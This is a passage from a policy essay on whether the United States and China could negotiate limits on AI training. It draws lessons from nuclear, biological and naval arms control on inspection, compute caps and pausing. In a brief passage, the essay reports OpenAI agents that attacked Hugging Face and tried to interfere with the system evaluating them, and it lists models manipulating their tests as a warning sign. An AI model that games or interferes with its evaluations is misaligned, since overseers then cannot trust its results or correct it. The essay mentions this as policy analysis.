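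Above all, the time horizon does not measure danger. A model that can work for weeks on a software project may be better at breaking into networks, but its time horizon does not show whether it would evade shutdown or help someone make a weapon. Negotiators need to know how quickly these dangerous abilities are growing. The quarterly tests that could track the gap between American and Chinese models could also measure this. If the scores barely moved over a year, governments could reasonably negotiate while training continued. But a year of talks without a halt would be very dangerous if models went from rarely breaking into a defended network to usually succeeding.

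Those tests would not show whether a halt helps or hinders negotiators, but the governments could find out by trying a three-month joint halt. At the present rate, the halt would prevent slightly less than one doubling of the time horizon, so neither side would risk much. If the two delegations settled more during the halt than in the three months before it, the governments would have good reason to renew it. If one side began negotiating more slowly as soon as training stopped, as McCloy thought the Soviet negotiators had, the other could let the halt expire.

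## Must inspection be settled before limits?

Negotiators have to decide which to settle first, the limits or the right to check them, even if companies stop training during the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union quarreled over the order in 1946, when the new United Nations tried to put atomic energy under international control. Only the United States had atomic bombs then, and it had very few.

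### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and inspect the rest. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working and its members had agreed on punishments. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first.

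| Step | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt a charter that gives the authority its powers and fixes the stages | Sign a treaty that bans making or using atomic weapons |
| 2 | Survey the world's uranium and put it under the authority | Destroy all existing bombs within three months of ratification |
| 3 | Hand over American know-how, plants and nuclear material in stages | Pass national laws against violations within six months |
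| 4 | Give up the bombs last, once control works | Set up international inspection under a second treaty (a later addition) |

American officials thought the Soviet sequence would disarm the United States in exchange for a promise. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies in Europe. Once the American bombs were gone, the United States would have had little left to trade for inspection. President Harry Truman wrote to Baruch in July that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world was unable to arm.

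The Soviet Union had its own reasons for suspicion. The uranium survey would have brought foreigners onto Soviet territory long before the United States gave up any bombs, and the surveyors could have identified targets for an atomic attack. Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation, recalls in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that Moscow relied on secrecy to protect its factories and bases from such an attack.

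Soviet leaders also could not count on the last stage ever arriving. According to a 1972 study printed for the US Congress, American negotiators never said when they would destroy the bombs, only that working safeguards had to come first. The commission would decide when each stage was complete, and ten of its twelve members generally favored the American plan. The government report behind the plan even reassured Americans that the working plants would still be in the United States if the plan collapsed halfway.

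The Soviet Union did make some concessions. In November 1946 Stalin approved adding inspection to the Soviet offer, after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were attacking the offer for lacking it (Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). In June 1947 Gromyko proposed inspectors with access to mines, plants and stockpiles, and in 1948 the Soviet Union offered to bring the ban and the controls into force together. The Western majority still objected that the inspectors would visit declared plants only periodically and could do little about hidden ones. The commission had already reported a deadlock in May 1948, after more than 200 meetings.

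A different order probably would not have saved the 1946 talks. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously work out how to enforce it, and that condition was missing. Still, each plan was easy to refuse because it asked the other country to give up its main protection first.

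An AI agreement could follow the same sequence as the Baruch Plan if China had to open its data centers at once while American companies slowed down only after Washington judged the inspections adequate. China would be safer if each group of sites it opened triggered a stated American limit.

### A ban without inspectors

Many governments have accepted limits without any checks. AMC Insights (2026) finds that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a fragile political choice. The best-known example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It bans developing, making and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but a country that suspects a violation can only consult the others or complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto. Britain's earlier draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate reports that someone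 had used such weapons, but the American and Soviet governments left that out.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union was hiding its weapons program behind an ostensibly civilian organization, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

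Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add inspections from 1995 to 2001. In July 2001 the US government rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefense and company secrets. In December 2022 the members set up a working group whose agenda included verification, and they hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The convention still had no standing international inspection system in August 2026, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026).

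The 1972 ban on biological weapons probably could not have been agreed without leaving out inspection, since the Soviet Union strongly resisted inspectors on its territory. But afterward the countries that wanted inspectors had little to offer in return, because they had already promised to give up the weapons. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei considers the easiest agreement to reach, could run into the same difficulty if governments signed it first and asked for access for inspectors later.

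### Inspection that came later

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also left the details of inspection for later, but it required inspection. The American and Soviet governments could not agree on the inspection article at first, so they left it blank in the matching drafts they presented in 1967. The final text obliged countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. These countries had to start negotiating the details within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and finish within another 18 months. A standard agreement was ready in 1971.

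Governments accepted these inspectors partly because nuclear plants are separate from most other industry and military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how officials in Bonn worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from West German nuclear companies. The officials did not mention any danger to other military forces, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

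IAEA inspectors mostly checked what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had run a secret bomb program, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access at short notice, lets them take environmental samples and requires information about uranium mines, to which Gromyko had offered access fifty years earlier. The protocol is voluntary, but more than 140 states have brought it into force.

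AI negotiators could copy the treaty's duty and its deadlines. But if the first inspectors could visit only declared data centers, they could miss undeclared ones, as the IAEA missed undeclared sites in Iraq. Governments could not reasonably wait another 29 years to fix that problem.

The United States and the Soviet Union waited 16 years for workable checks on another limit. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Neither ratified it at the time, though both said they would respect the cap, and in the 1980s American officials said the Soviet Union had probably broken it.

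Much of the disagreement came from the rocks. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield *Y* from its magnitude *M* with a formula roughly like

*M* = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *a* depends on the site. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so *a* was higher there. If an analyst uses a value of *a* that is 0.35 too low, a legal test of 100 kilotons looks like one of about 290. The 1974 text promised an exchange of geological data and calibration tests to prevent such errors, but only after ratification. American officials hesitated to ratify because they doubted the estimates, and so they did not get the data that could have improved them.

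In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union finally let each other measure an explosion at their own test sites. The visiting teams put cables in holes near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed them, which they could then compare with distant seismic readings. A new protocol in June 1990 gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests on site. The Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty 98 to 0, and it entered into force that December, after the Soviet Union had stopped testing. An AI agreement should therefore let engineers exchange, before ratification, the data they need to calibrate their sensors.

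### Experiments with no treaty in sight

Seismologists had meanwhile started working out how to monitor a complete test ban before one was agreed. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share earthquake data to detect nuclear explosions. The group ran large international trials in 1984 and 1991 and started another in 1995. When governments began negotiating a complete ban in 1994, they could therefore build on a system that scientists had already tried.

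In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and by July American scientists had instruments recording near the main Soviet test site. The Soviet Union had halted its own testing, so they had no Soviet explosions to measure, but they could study how well the ground carried seismic waves. Their presence also made it harder to argue that the Soviet Union would never accept American monitors.

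This work could start so early because earthquake readings reveal little about a country's military, and governments could take part without accepting any limits. It could not make governments want a ban, and they did not want one until the Cold War ended.

### Three inspections or seven

Better instruments could not settle how much inspection was enough. In early 1963, Daley recounts, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would visit the sites of suspicious tremors, because seismometers could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake. Khrushchev believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told the Soviets that two to four would be enough, but Dean remembered saying eight to ten.

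If monitors recorded 75 unexplained tremors in a year and five were secret tests, three randomly chosen inspections would have about a 19 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have about a 40 percent chance. Inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors, so the actual chances would be higher. But seismologists could not say whether 40 percent was enough, because that depended on how much the Soviet Union would gain from a few secret tests and how much it would lose if caught. The two governments also disagreed about how inspections would work, and the 1963 treaty avoided the dispute.

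The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley draws on, argues that "adequate" verification is a political choice. Instruments have known limits and measurable false-alarm rates, but people decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In the debate over a complete ban on nuclear tests, both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science alone. Opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but they assumed conditions that would make it easy. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed.

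### Access that reassures also exposes

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put more weight on the danger of inspection itself. Let *x* be the chance that a given level of access reveals cheating. The inspecting country needs *x* to reach *m*, the minimum that deters cheating. But inspectors with more access also see more of the host's other secrets. Above some maximum *M*, the inspecting country would gain more by using those secrets in a war or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. A deal that depends on inspectors is possible only if

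*m* ≤ *x* ≤ *M*.

If a country will comply only when cheating carries at least an 80 percent chance of detection, but access that raises the chance above 60 percent would expose its air defenses, no set of inspection rules will work for both sides. The minimum chance needed for compliance rises when the country could cheat quickly or when forbidden work resembles permitted work, and the maximum it can safely allow falls when inspectors must work near other secrets. If the country had no such secrets, it could safely open everything to inspectors, and a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat.

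The best evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see his palaces and question the office that had hidden the weapons programs, but that office also ran his bodyguard. American officials took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

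Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because spies could see the ships under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where they would have needed inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had, which its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard." So an agreement can work without inspectors if outsiders can see enough. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Quantify* that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance, which is fair if verification includes the use of spies and satellites.

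In the early 1980s, American negotiators demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify limits on missiles in Europe, then realized that they could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. They later proposed continuous monitoring at a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The 1987 treaty followed, though Gorbachev's different aims were also an important reason for it.

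Coe and Vaynman think domestic opponents of arms control matter mainly because safe inspections are usually too weak to satisfy them. Gallagher argues that opponents can also raise their standard for inspections whenever a deal is close. If she is right, negotiators would still fight over *m* even if they had a sensor that revealed no secrets.

### When permitted and forbidden work look alike

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies, looking at how easily outsiders can distinguish each one's military uses from its civilian uses and how deeply armies and economies depend on it. Where the uses look alike and the technology is widely used, they expect a "dead zone" in which inspectors need to see more than governments can safely reveal. Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology and recent space technology all fall in this zone. The only agreement they found there was the Biological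 Weapons Convention, which they consider badly flawed.

The history of long-range missiles is especially useful for AI. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the superpowers limited missile launchers in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe, in the later article, put more weight on military missiles becoming distinct from space rockets. Early on, the two used similar boosters and launch pads, but by the late 1960s the military missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger. Both explanations may be right, but the second suggests that governments could make AI easier to inspect without waiting for better sensors, by moving large training runs into separate buildings with no military work.

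Vaynman and Volpe themselves expect controls on AI to face insurmountable problems. They think inspectors would need to see inside the software to distinguish military from civilian systems, and that governments would refuse to allow this. They suggest regulating how countries use AI instead, but admit that violations would be discovered only after the damage was done. NIPP (2026), a publication of an American defense think tank, similarly objects that AI is a general-purpose capability and does not suit arms control's approach of counting and capping weapons.

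Both objections are stronger against a ban on military AI than against a limit on training. Inspectors who enforce a cap on computation do not need to know what the finished model is for, and large data centers are easy to see. The forecast also goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's data, which leave out technologies that only support or improve weapons. But data centers mix commercial, scientific and secret work, so Vaynman and Volpe are still right that inspections could expose secrets.

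### Daley's loop

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that these problems make each other worse in AI. He imagines the United States and China promising to declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Models could still improve, but neither country would be taken by surprise.

Suppose American negotiators ask for power readings every second from Chinese data centers. Chinese officials worry that the readings would reveal when the army uses the chips, so they offer daily averages. American senators who dislike the agreement point out that a daily average could hide a short run at a large site. To win their votes, the negotiators ask to put inspectors inside the data centers. Chinese officials now fear spying more and offer less, so the two sides end up further from agreement even though each has behaved reasonably.

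AI progress quickly changes both what inspections can reveal and how well limits work. Better software can find a hidden training run in inspection data, but it can also find a laboratory's schedule or bottlenecks. The inspecting side can store the data, so the host has to worry about what future software will find in it. Better training methods also keep weakening any compute threshold, because they produce more capable models with the same compute.

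Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Inspectors should learn whether the host is complying and as little else as possible, and the host should be able to check what they collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile government. He also wants experts to test claims about cheating under conditions agreed beforehand, so that opponents cannot invent a new technical objection each time a deal is close.

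Daley would start joint testing before governments harden their positions, and cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that this is possible. That group's work took two decades, so he proposes short rounds of work that could begin with separate national or unofficial trials. But he assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress. A government that expects a lasting, decisive lead would rather hide its progress from its rival, and sensors will not change that preference.

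### Where to start without trust

Negotiators can most safely start with what each side can already see. In the 1972 arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the satellites were used to count. The United States and China could promise not to disguise or bury data centers above 10 megawatts, which satellites can usually find, without either country having to admit inspectors.

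A full count of chips would reveal more, because it would show how much computing power a country has. China might resist it for the reason Britain resisted inspectors in the 1930s, and negotiators will probably have to offer a limit or some other concession in exchange. Access to military sites will be even harder to get. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, as Coe and Vaynman point out, much weaker access to military bases. An AI agreement could likewise begin with commercial data centers, though a government could then move forbidden work to its military ones.

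Engineers could begin testing sensors at once, using ordinary chips and public models. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Voluntary work can start easily, but participants can also easily abandon it. According to CISSM's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many supporters of binding treaties turned in the 1990s to voluntary openness and joint projects to secure nuclear weapons because they expected faster results. Russia ended most of its participation in those projects when relations with the United States worsened. Calibration data and results from the sensor tests would remain useful even if cooperation on AI stopped.

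A trial modeled on the 1988 experiment could show whether commercial data centers are ready for inspection. Each country would offer a site with about 1,000 chips and install sensors that both sides had examined. Over several weeks, the host would disguise thirty training runs as ordinary work, and the visiting inspectors would have to report each one before it finished. A system that normally catches 90 percent of such runs would have about a 4 percent chance of catching all thirty, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the system's detection rate is above 90 percent. The host might save its best disguises for real cheating, so the inspectors' colleagues should design some of the runs.

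A second team would search the same readings for secrets the host had planted, such as the size of a model or the hours when a pretend military customer used the chips. The host should supply this team, since foreign experts who found a secret would have good reason not to report it. If the inspectors detected the runs and the second team learned almost nothing, the two governments could put access to commercial data centers in the same agreement as their first limits. If the second team learned a lot, the governments would do better to start with limits that satellites can check, though these would cover only the largest sites.

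## Can a capability cap be named before talks begin?

Governments usually settle the size of a limit only after long negotiation, but US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed one on the first day of a naval conference in Washington, November 12, 1921. He told the other naval powers how many battleships each should keep and which ones to scrap. They did not have to accept his figures before attending, so the cap was an opening offer, not a precondition. Less than three months later, five powers signed a treaty that followed much of his proposal.

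### Hughes's offer

The United States, Britain and Japan had fought on the same side in the First World War, but by 1921 they were building battleships against each other. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) contains Hughes's speech and the full American plan. Under the plan, nobody would build a new battleship or battle cruiser for at least ten years. The three navies would scrap ships until their tonnage stood at roughly 5:5:3, a ratio Hughes drew from their existing fleets. He left the figures for France and Italy until later.

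He began by offering to scrap 15 unfinished American ships on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million. Including older ships, the United States would give up 846,000 tons, compared with 583,000 for Britain and 449,000 for Japan, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012).

Before the Washington conference, some people wanted to settle political disputes in East Asia first, and others wanted to limit arms first. Hughes proposed to start on arms at once while separate committees worked on the disputes. The Spectator (1921) called the American proposal "a great inversion," because diplomats normally discussed politics first and then tried to cut their forces to match. Hughes proposed binding limits in his first speech, so the treaty is not an example of harmless talks drifting into binding limits, although R Street cites it as a warning of that.

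According to the U.S. Naval Institute, ninety days of hard bargaining passed between Hughes's speech and the treaty. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that schoolchildren had helped pay for, so the United States and Britain each got two more modern ships. Japan also won a freeze on new American and British bases across much of the western Pacific. If Hughes had demanded that Japan accept his ratio before the conference, Japan would have had to do so without these concessions.

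### Why the other powers accepted

Battleships were suited to a cap because they were "easy to define and hard to hide," as 19FortyFive puts it. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun with a caliber above eight inches. It also specifies how many pounds make a ton and excludes fuel from the weight. Each country had to tell the others when it started building a replacement ship.

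The negotiators started from existing strength, but that baseline was not neutral. Hughes counted work already done on unfinished ships, which helped the United States because it had the most of them. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but got 60 percent.

All three governments were under pressure from the cost of building warships. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) describes a British government that had told its military to plan for ten years without a great war, and a US Congress determined to balance the budget. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, already knew his country could not afford the fleet it had planned. When the invitation came, he said he wanted to scrap the plan "when given a chance."

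Japan also feared losing a naval race. Its naval leaders told Katō to accept less than 70 percent because Japan "cannot compete with the United States numerically." President Warren Harding had privately planned to threaten a race if polite talk failed. War on the Rocks argues that the main lesson of the treaty is how much American power mattered. That power explains well why Japan accepted the ratio, but not why the agreement came so quickly, since American shipyards would have been just as strong if Hughes had opened with a vague appeal. His detailed offer probably helped by showing that the United States would make sacrifices too.

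### What the cap left out, and how it ended

Hughes had also proposed limiting the United States and Britain to 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines each, and Japan to 60 percent as much. Britain and France rejected the cruiser totals, and France refused to give up submarines. The treaty limited the size and guns of individual cruisers but not their number, and it set no total for submarines. Hughes left out aircraft because navies could easily convert commercial ones.

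Naval competition moved from battleships to cruisers. Costlow reports that Japan built fast, heavily armed cruisers that its navy intended as "substitutes" for battleships. The 10,000-ton maximum for cruisers became the size every navy wanted. A cap on large training runs could similarly push AI companies toward whatever the cap did not count.

On the day Japan accepted the unequal ratio, the naval officer Katō Kanji shouted that "war with America starts now." In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which under the treaty's terms ended it for every country two years later. Saito said in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system. A Foreign Office statement reproduced in Papers Past proposed replacing it with a "common upper limit", the same for every navy. Davis (1936) rejected the idea on behalf of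 the United States at a naval conference in London in January 1936, and Japan walked out.

The cap on battleships still lasted about 14 years. Japan seems to have accepted second place while it thought a race would leave it worse off, and to have left the agreement when it stopped believing that.

### Why a compute threshold wears out

The claim that AI has no equivalent of tonnage is too strong, because inspectors can count chips and estimate calculations. But a ton of battleship changed slowly, while a calculation buys more AI capability every year. Researchers describe this with effective compute, which is the physical computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data. If a treaty fixes the computation at *C* and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the effective compute it permits after *t* years is

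*E* = *C* × *g*ᵗ.

If efficiency triples each year, a fixed compute threshold permits nine times as much effective compute after two years. The naval treaty scheduled its technical review for eight years after it took effect. At that rate, a threshold left unchanged for eight years would permit about 6,600 times as much effective compute as at the start.

The threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate described in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). By that estimate, which covered 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year.

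Other estimates vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, is about ten times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Ho's figure includes better data and the training that follows a model's main run. The highest of these estimates, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, comes from tracking the model that reaches each level of capability with the least computation.

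| Estimate | Gain per year | What a fixed cap permits after two years | Time until a hundredth of the computation is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 2.6 times as much | About 10 years |
| 2024 estimate | 2.7 times | 7 times | About 4½ years |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 100 times | 2 years |
| MIRI | 60 times | 3,600 times | Just over 1 year |

A cap on training computation might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. Some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In one experiment that Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ calculations, and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times as large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that much of the measured progress would not have appeared if training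 runs had stopped growing. Researchers also need chips to test new methods, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes, so restricting computation may slow their work.

It is unclear how much this would help. Ho thinks better data may explain most of the gains, and companies could keep improving their data under a cap. If the cap applied only to single training runs, they could also run many small experiments. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would also require governments to restrict some research. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce against human researchers, and much harder once AI systems do the research.

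Two countries could also obey the same compute threshold and end up with unequal models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability, so the country with better methods would have the stronger model.

### Gains made after training

A threshold on training does not cover the computation a company uses to run the finished model. A model often gives better answers if it can work on a problem for longer, and that extra computation happens while people use it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes an August 2025 analysis that found that reasoning models, which work this way, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some tests. A freeze on training also would not stop growth in computing power or in the capacity to run AI agents. In November 2026, Epoch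 AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power of the chips had grown 2.6 times.

Companies can also use distillation. In an early example, a small model kept 97 percent of a larger one's abilities using 3 percent of the computation. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A treaty could count this computation toward the model's original total, but such small runs would be very hard to find.

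Regulators handle the decay by revising their thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update the EU's figure without a full vote of Parliament. Two rival governments have no shared body like the Commission to do this, so they would need either a schedule that lowers the cap automatically or a new negotiation for each change. A schedule based on the 2024 estimate would lower the cap about 20-fold in three years, while one based on Ho's would lower it 1,000-fold. A falling cap would also forbid companies to repeat training runs that were legal the year before, which the battleship limits never did.

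### Three kinds of cap

Hughes based his cap on existing strength, and AI negotiators could do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. A cap based on that advantage would set a ratio of 10 to 1, far more lopsided than the 10 to 6 naval ratio that many Japanese officers did not forgive. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favors a milder cap of this kind. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes his goal of "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

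A common ceiling, like the one Japan wanted in 1934, would let China catch up while American companies waited. If the ceiling is a compute threshold, however, the country with better methods keeps some advantage. This makes the offer easier for the leader to accept and less generous to the follower than it looks.

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and former chair of a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, would not set a cap in advance. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) writes, "Do not negotiate how fast AI should move. Negotiate when to brake." The parties would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research on its own, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, or a sharp rise in dangerous biological or hacking abilities. They would slow or stop specified kinds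 of development if the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up.

| Cap | What the leader must accept | What the follower must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the present ratio | A limit on its own growth | Second place for as long as the agreement lasts |
| Same ceiling for both | Waiting while its rival catches up | No chance to overtake |
| Applies at a warning sign | Reporting on its own models, and probably triggering the halt first | Stopping because of a model it may never have seen |

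Wagman's cap is the easiest to propose at the start, because nobody has to give anything up until a sign appears. But if only the country with the dangerous model then has to stop, that will usually be the leader, so the leader has a reason to hide the sign. If both have to stop, the follower may suspect the leader of raising the alarm to keep it from catching up. Outside testers with access to both countries' unreleased models could reduce both problems, but neither government has offered that access.

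The warning also has to come early enough. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every *d* months, the warning level is *W*, the level that nobody should reach is *D*, and testers examine models every *i* months. In the worst case a model passes *W* just after a test, and the parties have

*d* × log₂(*D* / *W*) − *i*

months left when they find out. If the ability doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon does, a warning set at a quarter of the dangerous level would leave 4.2 months with tests every three months. A warning set at half the dangerous level would leave less than three weeks.

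Some of Wagman's signs have arguably appeared already. She cites the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Models also write most of the code at leading AI companies. Negotiators would therefore have to set a numerical threshold for each sign. If they set the thresholds at today's level, Wagman's plan would become a pause that starts at signature.

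### Who decides when a pause ends?

A government asked to pause AI development will want to know when it can resume. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, asked supporters of a pause what measurable goal a pause between the United States and China would have to meet before it ended, who would decide whether it had met that goal, and what would happen if only one of the two countries thought it had. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduces his questions.

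Existing proposals differ on who would judge whether AI development is safe. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would last until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, and both founding members would have to agree to relax it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* would have developers show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross agreed red lines, such as copying itself without permission. National authorities could decide faster than two rivals acting together, but each government would be judging its own companies. Hughes's naval treaty had an end date, so its limits could lapse without anyone certifying that battleships had become safe.

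No measure of safety is likely to satisfy both governments at the same time, so the rule for what happens to the pause when they disagree matters a great deal. Suppose that each year each government has a 70 percent chance of wanting to continue the pause, independently of the other. If both must agree to renew it, the pause has a 49 percent chance of surviving one year and about a 12 percent chance of surviving three. If both must agree to end it, the chances are 91 percent and about 75 percent. A government that is unsure about pausing will prefer the first rule and one that fears catastrophe will prefer the second, but neither rule requires them to share a definition of safety.

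Negotiators should also settle how development restarts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better chips, higher spending and better methods together raise effective compute about tenfold a year. If all three continued through a two-year pause, the first training run afterward could use about 100 times the effective compute of the last one before it, which is the kind of dangerous jump the pause was meant to prevent. Hughes's plan regulated the restart by letting a navy start building a replacement only once the old ship was 17 years old and at least ten years had passed since signing. An AI agreement could raise its cap in small steps, with testers examining the models from each step before the next.

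Ball also asked whether the two governments would have to stop investors from funding laboratories elsewhere and revoke researchers' passports, and whether the agreement should therefore be global. The naval powers faced a version of this problem and promised not to build oversized warships for other countries or transfer their own. Governments can control chips in much the same way, but people are harder to control. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, but admits that this would fail if researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate. Ball's objection that such controls are typical of autocracies remains serious and grows stronger the longer a pause lasts.

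### Opening with a number

A president could open talks today with the outline of a cap, such as a limit on training that binds both countries and steps for lifting it. The specific number is harder to name in advance, because estimates of how quickly it would become outdated range from a factor of 1.6 a year to a factor of 60. Governments also have less financial reason to make a deal than they did in 1921, when taxpayers paid for battleships and scrapping them saved the government money. Investors pay for most AI development and expect a profit. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count.

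Engineers could narrow the uncertainty about decay without waiting for a treaty. Each year, teams in both countries could train a model to reach an agreed score on a harmless test, using as little computation as they can, and publish the amount. If the amount fell at a similar rate in both countries for two or three years, negotiators could write that rate into a schedule, and a leader could reasonably open talks with a number. If the results diverged widely, negotiators would have to set the number during the talks and change it often. Companies might keep their best methods out of the exercise, so the published rate could be too low.

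Testers could also check whether computation predicts danger well enough to be capped the way naval treaties capped tonnage, by comparing the computation used to train several dozen models with the models' scores on hacking and biology tests. If models below a proposed cap often scored higher than models above it, a compute threshold would be the wrong opening demand, and Wagman's warning signs would be a better one.

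A one-sided offer would be unacceptable even with better measurements. Hughes named the American ships he would scrap before he turned to Britain's and Japan's. An American president who wanted to open with a cap could likewise start by naming the training runs and data centers that American companies would give up.

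## Does an agreement that starts weak grow stronger?

People who want talks without preconditions expect small agreements to tighten over time. The ozone and climate treaties each started with a convention that limited nothing. Governments went on to end nearly all production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but greenhouse gas emissions are still close to their highest level ever.

### How governments tightened the ozone rules

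Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays a few years later. When governments met in Vienna in March 1985, those countries wanted everyone to adopt the same ban. The European Community wanted everyone to adopt its own existing cap on production capacity, which was well above what its factories produced. The governments signed a convention that provided for joint research and data exchange but set no controls on CFCs, and they agreed to keep negotiating.

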